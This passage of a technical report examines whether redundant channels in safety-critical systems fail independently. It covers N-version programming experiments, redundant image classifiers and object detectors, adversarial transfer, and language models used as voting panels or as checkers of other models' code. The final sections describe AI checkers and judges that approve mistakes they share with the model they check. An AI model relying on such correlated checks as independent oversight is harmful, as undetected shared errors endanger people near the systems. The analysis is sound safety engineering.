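| Chi-squared statistic | 538, with 3.84 as the usual limit for independence | Shows whether chance could explain the pattern | Depends on the number of tests as well as the strength of the dependence |

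The correlation coefficient is the covariance between the failures divided by the product of their standard deviations:

ρ = (P(both fail) − pA × pB) / √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB))

A correlation can be misleading when one channel is much worse than the other. If the camera misses 1% of obstacles, the lidar misses 10%, and the lidar misses every obstacle that the camera misses, the correlation is only about 0.30. But the lidar's conditional failure rate, given a camera miss, is 100%, so it provides no protection when the camera fails. A developer who follows EASA's wording and reports only a correlation could hide this lack of protection.

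The chi-squared test compares each count in the two-by-two table with the count expected if the channels failed independently. A result above the limit is good evidence that the failures are dependent. A result below it is weak evidence of independence if the channels failed only a few times during testing. The usual version of the chi-squared test is also unreliable when the expected number of joint failures under independence is less than about five.

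A safety case should therefore use the upper bound on the joint failure rate as its main figure and report the conditional failure rate next to it. The other measures are more useful for finding out what is wrong with a design.

### Choosing a baseline for independence

Judging whether two channels fail together too often requires an expected rate of joint failure as a baseline. The obvious baseline is the product of their overall failure rates. In the example, the camera misses 0.316% of obstacles in service and the lidar misses 0.198%, so the expected rate of both missing the same obstacle is about 6 in a million. Another baseline assumes that the channels fail independently within each condition but allows both to fail more often in hazardous conditions.

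| Baseline | Predicted joint misses per million | Measured joint misses compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Independent overall | 6 | 48 times as many |
| Independent within each condition | 62 | 5 times as many |

The difference between the two baselines is the effect of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. The remaining factor of five could come from shared training data or from differences in difficulty within the hazardous conditions.

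Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much the choice can matter. They reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 451 models to 11,994 harder questions. Earlier baselines had taken account of how accurate each model was, but not how difficult each question was. Jo and colleagues added difficulty with a model from educational testing:

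P(correct) = Φ(a × ability + d)

Here, d reflects how easy the question is, a reflects how well the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. With this baseline, the excess correlations shrank substantially, and some turned slightly negative.

This does not prove that the models were independent, because the analysis estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the affected questions just look difficult. When Jo and colleagues analysed only models from OpenAI, which probably have much in common, the correlations almost disappeared, but they reappeared when the team added models from other developers. Jo and colleagues also prove that any pattern of joint failures is consistent with independence if the baseline is flexible enough.

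If a developer's two obstacle detectors both miss a person in grey overalls, the developer cannot tell from the test results alone whether such people are hard to see or just missing from the training data. Someone who analyses only OpenAI's models has a similar problem. Testing additional models from unrelated developers could help to distinguish the two explanations, even if those models are never installed in the vehicle.

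Gottschalk and colleagues used two networks' uncertainty as a sign of how difficult each test image was. They sorted the images into eight equal groups, from most to least certain, and tested for independence within each group. They rejected independence even in the group with the weakest correlation.

For a safety claim, the right baseline is the product of the two channels' failure rates, because that is the figure a developer who assumes independence would use. A pedestrian whom both channels miss is in the same danger whether the cause is a difficult image or a shared dataset. Baselines that account for difficulty are useful for choosing a remedy. Jo and colleagues recommend justifying the baseline by theory instead of fitting it to the data, then repeating the analysis with other reasonable baselines. An assessor should be suspicious of a report that gives results only for the baseline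 that produces the lowest correlation.

### How many tests are needed

If a channel passes N independent tests without a failure, its failure probability is below 3/N with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A channel that passes 3,000 tests therefore has a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, with the same confidence.

If two such channels were independent, the probability of both failing together would be below 1 in a million. About 3,700 failure-free tests of each channel would support this figure with 95% confidence for the pair. Without assuming independence, the pair would have to be tested together 3 million times with no joint failure. The assumption of independence therefore replaces more than 99% of the testing.

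Wrongly assuming that channels fail independently can be a serious mistake. If two channels each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands and the correlation between their failures is only 0.1, the probability that both fail on the same demand is about 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.001² ≈ 0.0001, or about 100 times what it would be if they were independent. In 3,000 joint tests, the developer would expect only 0.3 joint failures and would have a 74% chance of seeing none.

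Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the joint failure probability directly. For a target of 1 in a million, their formula gives about 2.7 million pairs of observations, even if the true correlation is zero.

They also applied this to automated driving, using German road deaths in 2019. Under their most favourable assumptions, showing directly that a perception system is safe enough would require 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's gross domestic product that year. Two independent subsystems would reduce the number to 52 million images, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion.

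A developer can make a more modest claim with less data by measuring the conditional failure rate. Suppose the camera is known to fail on 1 in 1,000 demands. The developer collects the camera's failures and checks whether the lidar detected the obstacle each time.

| Claim about the lidar when the camera fails | Camera failures needed, with no lidar failure | Demands needed | Joint failure probability |
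|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at most 10% of the time | 30 | 30,000 | At most 1 in 10,000 |
| Fails at most 1% of the time | 300 | 300,000 | At most 1 in 100,000 |
| Fails at most 0.1% of the time, as if independent | 3,000 | 3 million | At most 1 in a million |

A developer who can run 30,000 tests can claim that the second channel reduces misses by a factor of ten, but not by a factor of a thousand.

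Detecting dependence is much easier than ruling it out. In the example with 1% hard inputs, 1,000 tests on those inputs would produce about 250 joint failures, while 1,000 randomly chosen demands would produce two or three. EASA already suggests that applicants identify the parts of the operational design domain where a model's errors concentrate. A developer could do this for both channels and compare the results before paying for a large test. If the difficult areas overlap, the developer can change the design early. The channels may still share a weakness that nobody thought to test, even if no overlap appears.

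The calculations also assume that the tests are independent. If a car records 30 images a second of one pedestrian, those images are not 30 independent tests. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that images are probably highly correlated if the car has moved less than a metre between them, and that little correlation remains after ten metres. It is safer to count each encounter as one test, however many images the car records.

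Pai's example of an aircraft warning system shows how much independence can matter. The system looks for No Entry signs in sequences of 12 images and confirms a sign if it appears in at least six. If the network misses a sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the system fails to confirm about 1 sign in 20,000, well below the limit of 1 in 5,000. But if glare hides some signs in all 12 images and causes all of the misses, the system fails to confirm 1 sign in 10, the same rate as with a single image.

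### The obstacle detector for freight trains

Gleirscher and colleagues' design for a driverless freight train is one of the few published designs with both a numerical target and a proposed test for independence. Each of its three modules has two camera channels, preferably one using a neural network and one using conventional image processing. Assuming a 4% miss rate per channel and full independence, they calculated 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous misses per hour, below the limit of 10⁻⁷.

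The team needs three modules because a single module's failure rate is far above the limit. This is true of both the 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour the team reports and the 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour that follows from its own inputs, two demands a day and a miss probability of 0.0016. The European rail standard EN 50129 allows this kind of redundancy only against random hardware faults, so the team proposes certification under UL 4600 instead.

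Their test for independence has four steps:

1. Run both channels on the same images in the same order.
2. For each image, use an explanation method to find the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer.
3. Apply a chi-squared test to see whether the two sets of pixels are statistically independent.
4. If they are not, retrain the network on different data or change its structure, and repeat the test.

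Gleirscher and colleagues multiply the channels' miss probabilities, wrongly inferring that the misses are independent because the pixels are. One channel might recognise a fallen tree by its outline and the other by its colour, so that they rely on different pixels, but both could still miss the tree when it is covered in snow. The test could also reject a good pair of channels, because two channels that correctly detect a tree are both likely to rely on the pixels that show it.

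Testing the misses directly would be simpler. If each channel misses 4% of obstacle images and the channels fail independently, the expected number of joint misses in 3,100 images is about five, which is enough for an ordinary chi-squared test. If the correlation between their misses were 0.1, the expected number would be about 17, and the test would very probably detect the correlation.

With two demands a day, all six channels in the three-module design may miss the same obstacle at most about 1.2 times per million demands. If the modules were independent of each other, the design would stay within this limit with a correlation as high as about 0.23 between the two channels in each module. Dependence between the modules is much more dangerous. Each channel misses 40,000 times per million demands, so all six may share no more than about 1 in 33,000 of its misses.

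Demonstrating this directly would require about 2.5 million independent obstacle images, none of which all six channels miss. Gleirscher and colleagues propose training the modules differently and giving them different image-recognition software, which may well reduce joint misses. But the calculated hazard rate depends on a degree of independence that their pixel test cannot establish.

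## What experiments show about shared errors

Researchers have tested the assumption that redundant components fail independently since the 1980s, first on ordinary software and later on neural networks. Their experiments address two easily confused questions: whether redundancy reduces failures at all, and whether it reduces them as much as independence would. A redundant design can fail much less often than a single component and still fail a hundred times more often than it would if its components failed independently.

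### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known experiment is still Knight and Leveson's from 1986, described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately and were not allowed to discuss the project. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

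The researchers compared 241 results for each of the million random inputs with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

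The common faults turned up in programs from both universities, so a shared education does not explain the result. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which can give a wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

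### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of this kind of redundant software, and several of his former students rejected Knight and Leveson's result. They argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

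| Criticism | Reply |
|---|---|
| The students' programming was casual | On average the programs failed on 0.07% of inputs, far less than in the UCLA experiments that published a rate |
| 200 acceptance tests are too few | The students had already tested their programs, and the 200 tests only screened them for the experiment |
| Two wrong programs do no harm if their answers differ | A majority that fails still leaves the system without a correct answer |
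| The task was too small to allow real diversity | UCLA's much longer specification prescribed the algorithms, which left less room for diversity |

The critics also pointed to a later UCLA experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare. The UCLA team counted faults but did not test whether the programs failed on the same inputs. In the 1986 programs, faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code, made programs fail on the same inputs.

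A NASA experiment is the best evidence against the critics' explanation. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) studied 20 versions of an aerospace program, written by 60 programmers from four universities. The research team used a development method close to UCLA's and included one of the critics, John Kelly. According to Knight and Leveson, this team too found that the failures were not independent.

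The critics were right that small student programs for a single task are a narrow basis for general conclusions. Knight and Leveson had expressed the same reservation in 1986, and they never concluded that diverse software was useless. In their data, the average failure rate fell roughly 18-fold, from 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004 for groups of three that decided by majority vote. Littlewood and colleagues cite a tenfold improvement for the same experiment.

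In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli object to relying on diversity for extreme reliability, such as the one failure per billion hours that aviation allows for its most critical systems. They conclude that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates.

### How much later programs gained

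Diverse software did much better in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, a 2005 study by Cai, Michael Lyu (one of the former critics) and Vouk. Thirty-four teams of four students in Hong Kong each wrote a program to estimate an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which might have failed. After about 1,200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran the programs on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty programs never failed. Two programs failed together on 57 inputs, and no input made three fail. If failures were independent, the published failure counts would imply about 63 joint failures, close to the 57 observed.

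The individual pairs look less independent. One pair failed together 25 times, compared with about 8 expected under independence, while another never failed together, compared with about 17 expected. Each fault appeared only under particular combinations of sensor failures, so some pairs failed together more often than expected and others less often, and the differences happened to cancel out. The result also depends on just four faulty programs, one of which contained an answer that its programmers had typed in to satisfy a particular test.

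Cai and colleagues claim that groups of three were 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as single programs. But they count each joint failure in only one group of three, although every pair of programs belongs to 32 such groups. Correcting this reduces the gain to a factor of about 460.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to generate 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

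The table compares the three experiments. The last column uses the programs' published failure rates and assumes that they fail independently.

| Programs | Failures per million inputs, one program | Failures per million inputs, majority of three | Actual gain | Gain under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 by students (1986) | 702 | about 40 | 18 times | 640 times |
| 34 by student teams (2005) | 1,390 | 3 | 460 times | 410 times |
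| 48 by AI agents (2026) | 387 | 131 | 3 times | 1,250 times |

Redundancy helped in every case, but the improvement ranged from threefold to several hundredfold. Even the threefold gain partly reflects one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures in the 2026 experiment. Discarding that program would have reduced the average number of failures from 387 to about 173 without any voting.

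Superficial differences between the AI-written programs did little to reduce shared failures. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) had similarly concluded from the human-written programs that minor changes to the development environment would not reduce shared failures much.

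A larger study of AI-written code, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 short problems and 12 language models. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the gain possible with independent errors. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

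### Redundant image classifiers

Faults in a program come from mistakes made by the people, or now the AI agents, who write it, but a neural network's errors come largely from its data. Gottschalk and colleagues therefore separately varied the training data, the architecture and the initialisation (the method of choosing random starting values). They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the correlation between their errors. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

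| What differed between the two networks | Correlation, letters | Correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deliberate | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Initialisation | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Training data | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Only the training data made a clear difference. The architectures differed only slightly, since the second network just had one more layer of the same kind.

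Separate data lowered the correlation but did not reduce the number of joint failures, and the networks with separate data each made more errors. The published averages imply a joint failure rate of about 6.5% for letters, whether or not the networks shared their data. For photographs, the joint failure rate rose from about 22% with shared data to 26% with separate data.

The team also trained committees of five networks. In one version, all five saw the same image of a letter. In the other, each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, a crude stand-in for different sensors. The table shows how the ordinarily trained committees did. The columns for independence were calculated as if all five networks had the average accuracy measured in each case (91% for letters and 75% for digits).

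| | Letters, same image | Letters, if independent | Digits, five angles | Digits, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one network right | 96% | over 99.99% | 97% | 99.9% |
| At least three right | 92% | 99.4% | 82% | 90% |
| All five right | 85% | 62% | 39% | 24% |

Gottschalk and colleagues predict that, if errors were independent, at least three of the five networks would be right for 96% of letters. That figure is too low for networks this accurate, so the true shortfall is larger than their table suggests. All five networks were wrong on about 4% of letters, while independent networks would all have been wrong on about 6 in a million.

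How much redundancy helped depended on the input. Adding the five networks' outputs together raised accuracy on letters by only about one percentage point over a single network. On the digits seen from five angles, it raised accuracy from a single-network average of 75% to 89%. The average correlation on the digits was only 0.24, although each network had a harder task because some angles hide much of the digit.

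The researchers then tried to make the networks more independent by penalising them during training for making the same mistakes. A moderate penalty reduced the correlation between two letter networks to about 0.5 and made the pair almost one percentage point more accurate. A very strong penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but it also lowered the networks' average accuracy from 91% to 72%. The penalty brought no further benefit with the five viewing angles.

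Doran and Reif (2020) describe a simpler experiment in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*. It used a comparison found in many safety systems, which accept an answer only if two channels agree. They paired networks that read handwritten digits. One was fully connected, so every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before, and the other was convolutional, so it scans the image for local patterns.

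| Networks | Wrong answers accepted | No answer because they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected alone | 1.60% | – |
| Convolutional alone | 0.42% | – |
| Two fully connected networks with different numerical precision | 1.12% | 0.73% |
| Fully connected and convolutional | 0.19% | 1.58% |

The mixed pair accepted fewer than half as many wrong answers as the better network alone, but at least 28 times as many as it would have if the two networks' errors were independent. Independent networks would both be wrong on less than 0.01% of digits, and would pick the same wrong digit even less often. The pair also gave no answer for 1.58% of digits, which is acceptable for a machine that can stop safely but not for one that has to keep moving.

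Doran and Reif also split the 60,000 training images between two convolutional networks and added their outputs. Together, the networks classified 99.57% of digits correctly, compared with 99.58% for a single network trained on all the images. Dividing a fixed dataset makes each network worse, which can cancel the benefit of having two. Collecting new data for the second channel avoids this problem but takes extra work.

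### Object detectors and different sensors

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) uses a driving simulator, which is closer to pedestrian detection than digit recognition is. It compares several cameras that feed one network with several networks that share one camera. Its main measure, coverage, is the share of detections on which at least one channel is right, averaged over the images. Errors include missed objects and false alarms.

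| Number of channels | Coverage, same network with shifted cameras | Coverage, different networks with one camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 86.7% | 93.2% |
| 5 | 90.3% | 95.6% |

A second network covered as many errors as four additional cameras. But the additional cameras were only 30 to 60 centimetres from the central one, and the researchers scored all of them against what the central camera could see. Cameras on opposite sides of a vehicle might do better.

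The type of network also mattered. Two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, were both wrong on about 16% of detections. In the best pair of unrelated designs, both networks were wrong on only 7%. Nagao and Machida do not compare their pairs with independence, but a rough calculation from their figures suggests that independent channels with the same error rates would both be wrong on about 4% of detections at most. The unrelated designs are much closer to independence than the two YOLO networks, but they still fail together nearly twice as often as independence allows.

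Coverage is also an upper limit, because the vehicle has no way to determine which network is right. Under majority voting, four different networks achieved a detection score of at best 0.609 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.588 for the best single network. Combining the answers lost most of the potential benefit.

None of these experiments used a real camera and a real lidar. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a method suited to measuring such a pair. It runs a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recorded scenes and notes which of them detects each object, which gives the four counts for a joint test. It also separates objects by distance, because lidar returns and image detail decline differently with range. Two channels could complement each other well at 20 metres and both fail at 80, so a single average could mislead an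 assessor.

Using different sensors does not protect against faults introduced after the sensor. Possenti and colleagues list frozen frames, delayed data and calibration errors among the faults that can undermine redundancy. A calibration error shifts the measured position of objects while each sensor still appears healthy. Their work classifies faults and does not measure how often they occur, but it suggests that joint tests should include the complete processing chain, not just clean recordings.

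### Attacks that fool more than one model

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input, such as a pattern on a sign, that makes a network make a mistake. The attack transfers if it also fools a network it was not designed for. Testing networks together on ordinary inputs reveals little about this risk, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Two detectors might make the same error in only one of a million normal scenes, but an attacker could still search for that error and reproduce it.

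A second sensor does not rule out shared errors. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites a 2021 security paper, "Invisible for both camera and LiDAR", on physical attacks against systems that merge the two sensors. Such an attack differs somewhat from one that transfers, since the attacker can target both sensors from the start. This case is more worrying for a redundant design, because an attacker who knows there are two channels has reason to target both.

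A developer can directly measure how often attacks transfer between two channels by designing attacks against one and counting how many also fool the other. The developer should then repeat the test with attacks designed against both at once. A low transfer rate in the first test is weak evidence that the system will withstand the second, and the developer should not include either result in a random failure rate.

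### Which differences help most

The experiments used different tasks and measures, so they support only a rough ranking. The table lists kinds of diversity from the weakest measured effect to the strongest, then those the experiments did not measure.

| Difference between channels | Measured effect | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting values | Correlation still above 0.7 | Small images only |
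| Minor change of architecture | No clear effect | One additional layer |
| Training data | Correlation down by about 0.1, but no fewer joint failures | Small images, less accurate networks |
| Very different architecture | Shared errors of 7% instead of 16% in simulated driving | One simulated town |
| Different view of the object | Correlation of about 0.24 | Artificial digits, and much less benefit from slightly shifted cameras |
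| Different type of sensor | Not measured | Strong physical reasons to expect a benefit |
| Different task, such as finding clear floor instead of people | Not measured | Depends on the hazard |
| Conventional method | Not measured | Depends on what the method can detect |

The position of training data is the least certain. In the experiments, both halves of the data came from the same collection, so they had the same gaps. A second dataset, collected in other places and seasons and labelled by other annotators, could have a much larger effect than the measured 0.1, particularly on hazards that the first dataset lacks.

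The experiments provide the least evidence about the differences that engineers have most reason to trust. For instance, none of them counted how often a camera network and a conventional lidar routine miss the same person. Until someone does, a developer can use the ranking to decide which design to build and test first. The ranking does not provide a correlation that could be used in a safety case, because the same kind of diversity produced very different results in different experiments.

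## Using language models as components or as checkers

Engineers can use large language models as components or as checkers in safety-critical systems. A chemical plant might have three models read a maintenance report and vote on whether a pump is safe to restart. An engineer might have one model write the braking routine for a warehouse truck and another test it. Although the finished routine contains no machine learning, it may have a mistake that both models missed.

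### How often language models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on the public leaderboard Helm and of 349 models on another leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. On the other leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

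Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after controlling for company and architecture. On Helm, a shared company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by about 5. On the other leaderboard, the figures were about 7 points for a shared company and about 1 for accuracy. If a plant replaces its models with more accurate ones, the new models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

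A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A buyer who chose them as separate channels would have had almost no diversity and no document showing the problem.

Agreement on wrong answers differs from the joint failure probability because it is measured only on questions that both models got wrong. It matters most when a system accepts an answer because two models agree. If the question is what maximum pressure the plant's pump can take, two different wrong answers raise an alarm, but two identical ones pass. If the question is only whether the pump is safe to restart, two wrong answers always match. The random baseline also does not account for some wrong answers being more plausible than others, which is part of the dispute over baselines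 for independence.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the estimated probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and stayed as high after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

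Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". The figures do not fully support this, because the models' errors are all measured against the same outcomes. Two people who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake. Some of the correlation between the models' errors likewise comes from events that nobody could have predicted.

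Some pairs of models are much less correlated than others. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the deviations of a Claude model and a Gemini model had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while every pair among eight other models reached at least 0.85. A developer therefore has to measure the correlation for the specific pair and task.

### How many independent opinions a panel contains

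Averaging several forecasts reduces the error only to the extent that the individual errors cancel out. If N forecasters have equally variable errors, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent forecasters:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten forecasters with ρ = 0.68, this gives

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 10 / 7.12 ≈ 1.4

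Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this correlation on questions with one true and one false answer. It was 0.68 between repeated runs of the same model, averaged over four small models, and 0.40 between different models. Ten different models would therefore count as 2.2 independent forecasters. Adding more copies of the same model barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, and this limit is about 1.5 for ρ = 0.68.

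Other researchers found similar numbers on quite different tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to classify software. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates.

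| Panel | Number of models or runs | Correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, true or false answers (Begin and colleagues) | 10 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Different models, true or false answers (Begin and colleagues) | 10 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Different models, pairs of sentences (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Different models, software packages (*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages*) | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
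| Different models, numerical estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error*) | 30 | 0.59 | 1.65 |

In Kohli's main test, the majority of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and about 9% of those answers were wrong. The correct answers came from a majority of 100 people, who sometimes disagreed, so a few of the apparent errors may be matters of interpretation. Even so, an operator should not treat a unanimous vote as almost certainly right.

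Part of the correlation comes from preference optimisation, a training step in which a chat model learns to favour answers that people or other models have rated highly. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 before and after this step. The correlation between runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger one. Making a model choose its words more randomly reduced the correlation, but this cannot add knowledge that the model lacks.

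The effective number is useful for averages, but it does not give the probability that every model fails. Suppose two copies each fail on 1% of demands, and their failures have a correlation of 0.68. The probability that both fail is 0.68 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01² ≈ 0.68%. The formula counts them as 1.19 independent models, and using that number as an exponent gives 0.01^1.19 ≈ 0.42%, which is too low.

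With three or more models, pairwise correlations are not enough to determine how often all of them fail together. For example, if three models each fail on 10% of demands and every pair fails together on 2%, all three could fail together on 2% of demands or never. The effective number of independent models is 2.45 in both cases.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%. For the plant's pump, the developer should therefore count how often all three models wrongly approve a restart, rather than derive this figure from correlations.

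### How far the results carry over to safety functions

None of these studies tested a safety function, and the differences work in both directions.

The test questions are hard, so models often get a fifth or more of them wrong. A model that decides whether to restart a pump would need to fail far less often, and its remaining failures might be more or less correlated with another model's. If a correlation of 0.4 carried over to two models that each fail once in 1,000 demands, both would fail on the same demand about 400 times in a million, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent.

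Some evidence suggests that failures are less independent in rare cases. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* separates ordinary tests from edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Shared failures exceeded the number expected under independence by an average of 2.0 standard deviations for ordinary tests and 3.4 for edge cases. Part of this increase is because each problem had about twice as many edge tests as ordinary ones, which makes the same correlation easier to detect.

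The format of the questions also affects how often all the models fail together. Chen gave many models 79 science questions, first with multiple-choice options and then without. With the options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without them, all the models failed on 10 of the 79. A maintenance report does not come with a list of possible answers, so multiple-choice tests may make a panel look safer than it is.

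Other features of the experiments exaggerate the problem. Begin and colleagues used questions designed around popular misconceptions, which they acknowledge may raise the correlation. Most of their models were small, and Spiro's were several generations old by the end of 2026. But Kim and colleagues' finding on accuracy gives no reason to expect newer models to be more independent.

The results are a good reason not to assume independence, but the plant's developer would still need a joint test on maintenance reports, including reports of dangerous pumps.

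Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose candidates for that test. They compress the text of two models' answers separately and then together. If joint compression saves a lot of space, the answers share many patterns. Corrected for length and the mix of characters, the measure weakly predicted which pairs of 38 models would share wrong answers on unrelated tests. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The method needs only the models' answers, so a buyer can use it even if suppliers refuse to disclose their training data.

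### One model checking another's work

A checker is most dangerous when it approves a mistake. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated less accurate models because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It often overrated models from its own company more.

Choosing a checker from another model family may not help much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared how pairs drawn from 15 open models judged whether fixed claims were true, estimating each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one estimation method, pairs from different families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 instead of 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% instead of 9.8%). With another method, that share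 was higher for pairs from different families (8.9% instead of 8.4%).

The rate of joint errors depends on each model's accuracy as well as on the correlation between their errors. Suppose a model and a checker from the same family each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim about 9.8% of the time. If the developer switches to a checker from another family that accepts 30% of false claims, and the correlation falls to 0.26, that rate rises to about 10.8%, so the more diverse pair is worse.

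Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The developer gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "the truck stops when the bumper switch opens" and "the truck does not stop when the bumper switch opens". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and if both models do so, they share an error. Counting these cases gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because the check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which are consistent answers.

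A language model checking code finds many more faults if it writes its tests before seeing the code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write tests for faulty programs. Tests written after a model had seen the faulty code found about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone. A model that has seen a wrong calculation may copy it into the test as the expected result. The truck's maker should therefore have the tests written before the checker sees the braking routine, but even then most faults of this kind could remain.

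*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) compared a fresh copy of the same model with a model from another company. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services and tests for them. The experimenters then measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests detected.

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the program | 85% |
| A fresh copy of the same model, without the earlier conversation | 95% |
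| GPT-5.5, without the earlier conversation | 85% |

The fresh copy did better than the original because it tested interactions that the original had programmed correctly but left untested. The other company's model brought no improvement. Since the experiment used only one such model, this result could be due to either a lack of diversity or a lack of skill at writing tests.

The experiment also could not show whether a fresh copy would repeat a misunderstanding, the case that matters most for redundancy, because all of the programs that Claude wrote were correct. If the specification for the braking routine is ambiguous, two copies of one model may well misinterpret it in the same way. The fresh copy's tests would also have blocked 8 of 15 correct programs, even after the experimenters allowed for a defect in their own test software.

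*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that tests written by language models concentrate on the errors that language models tend to make and miss more of the faults in code written by people.

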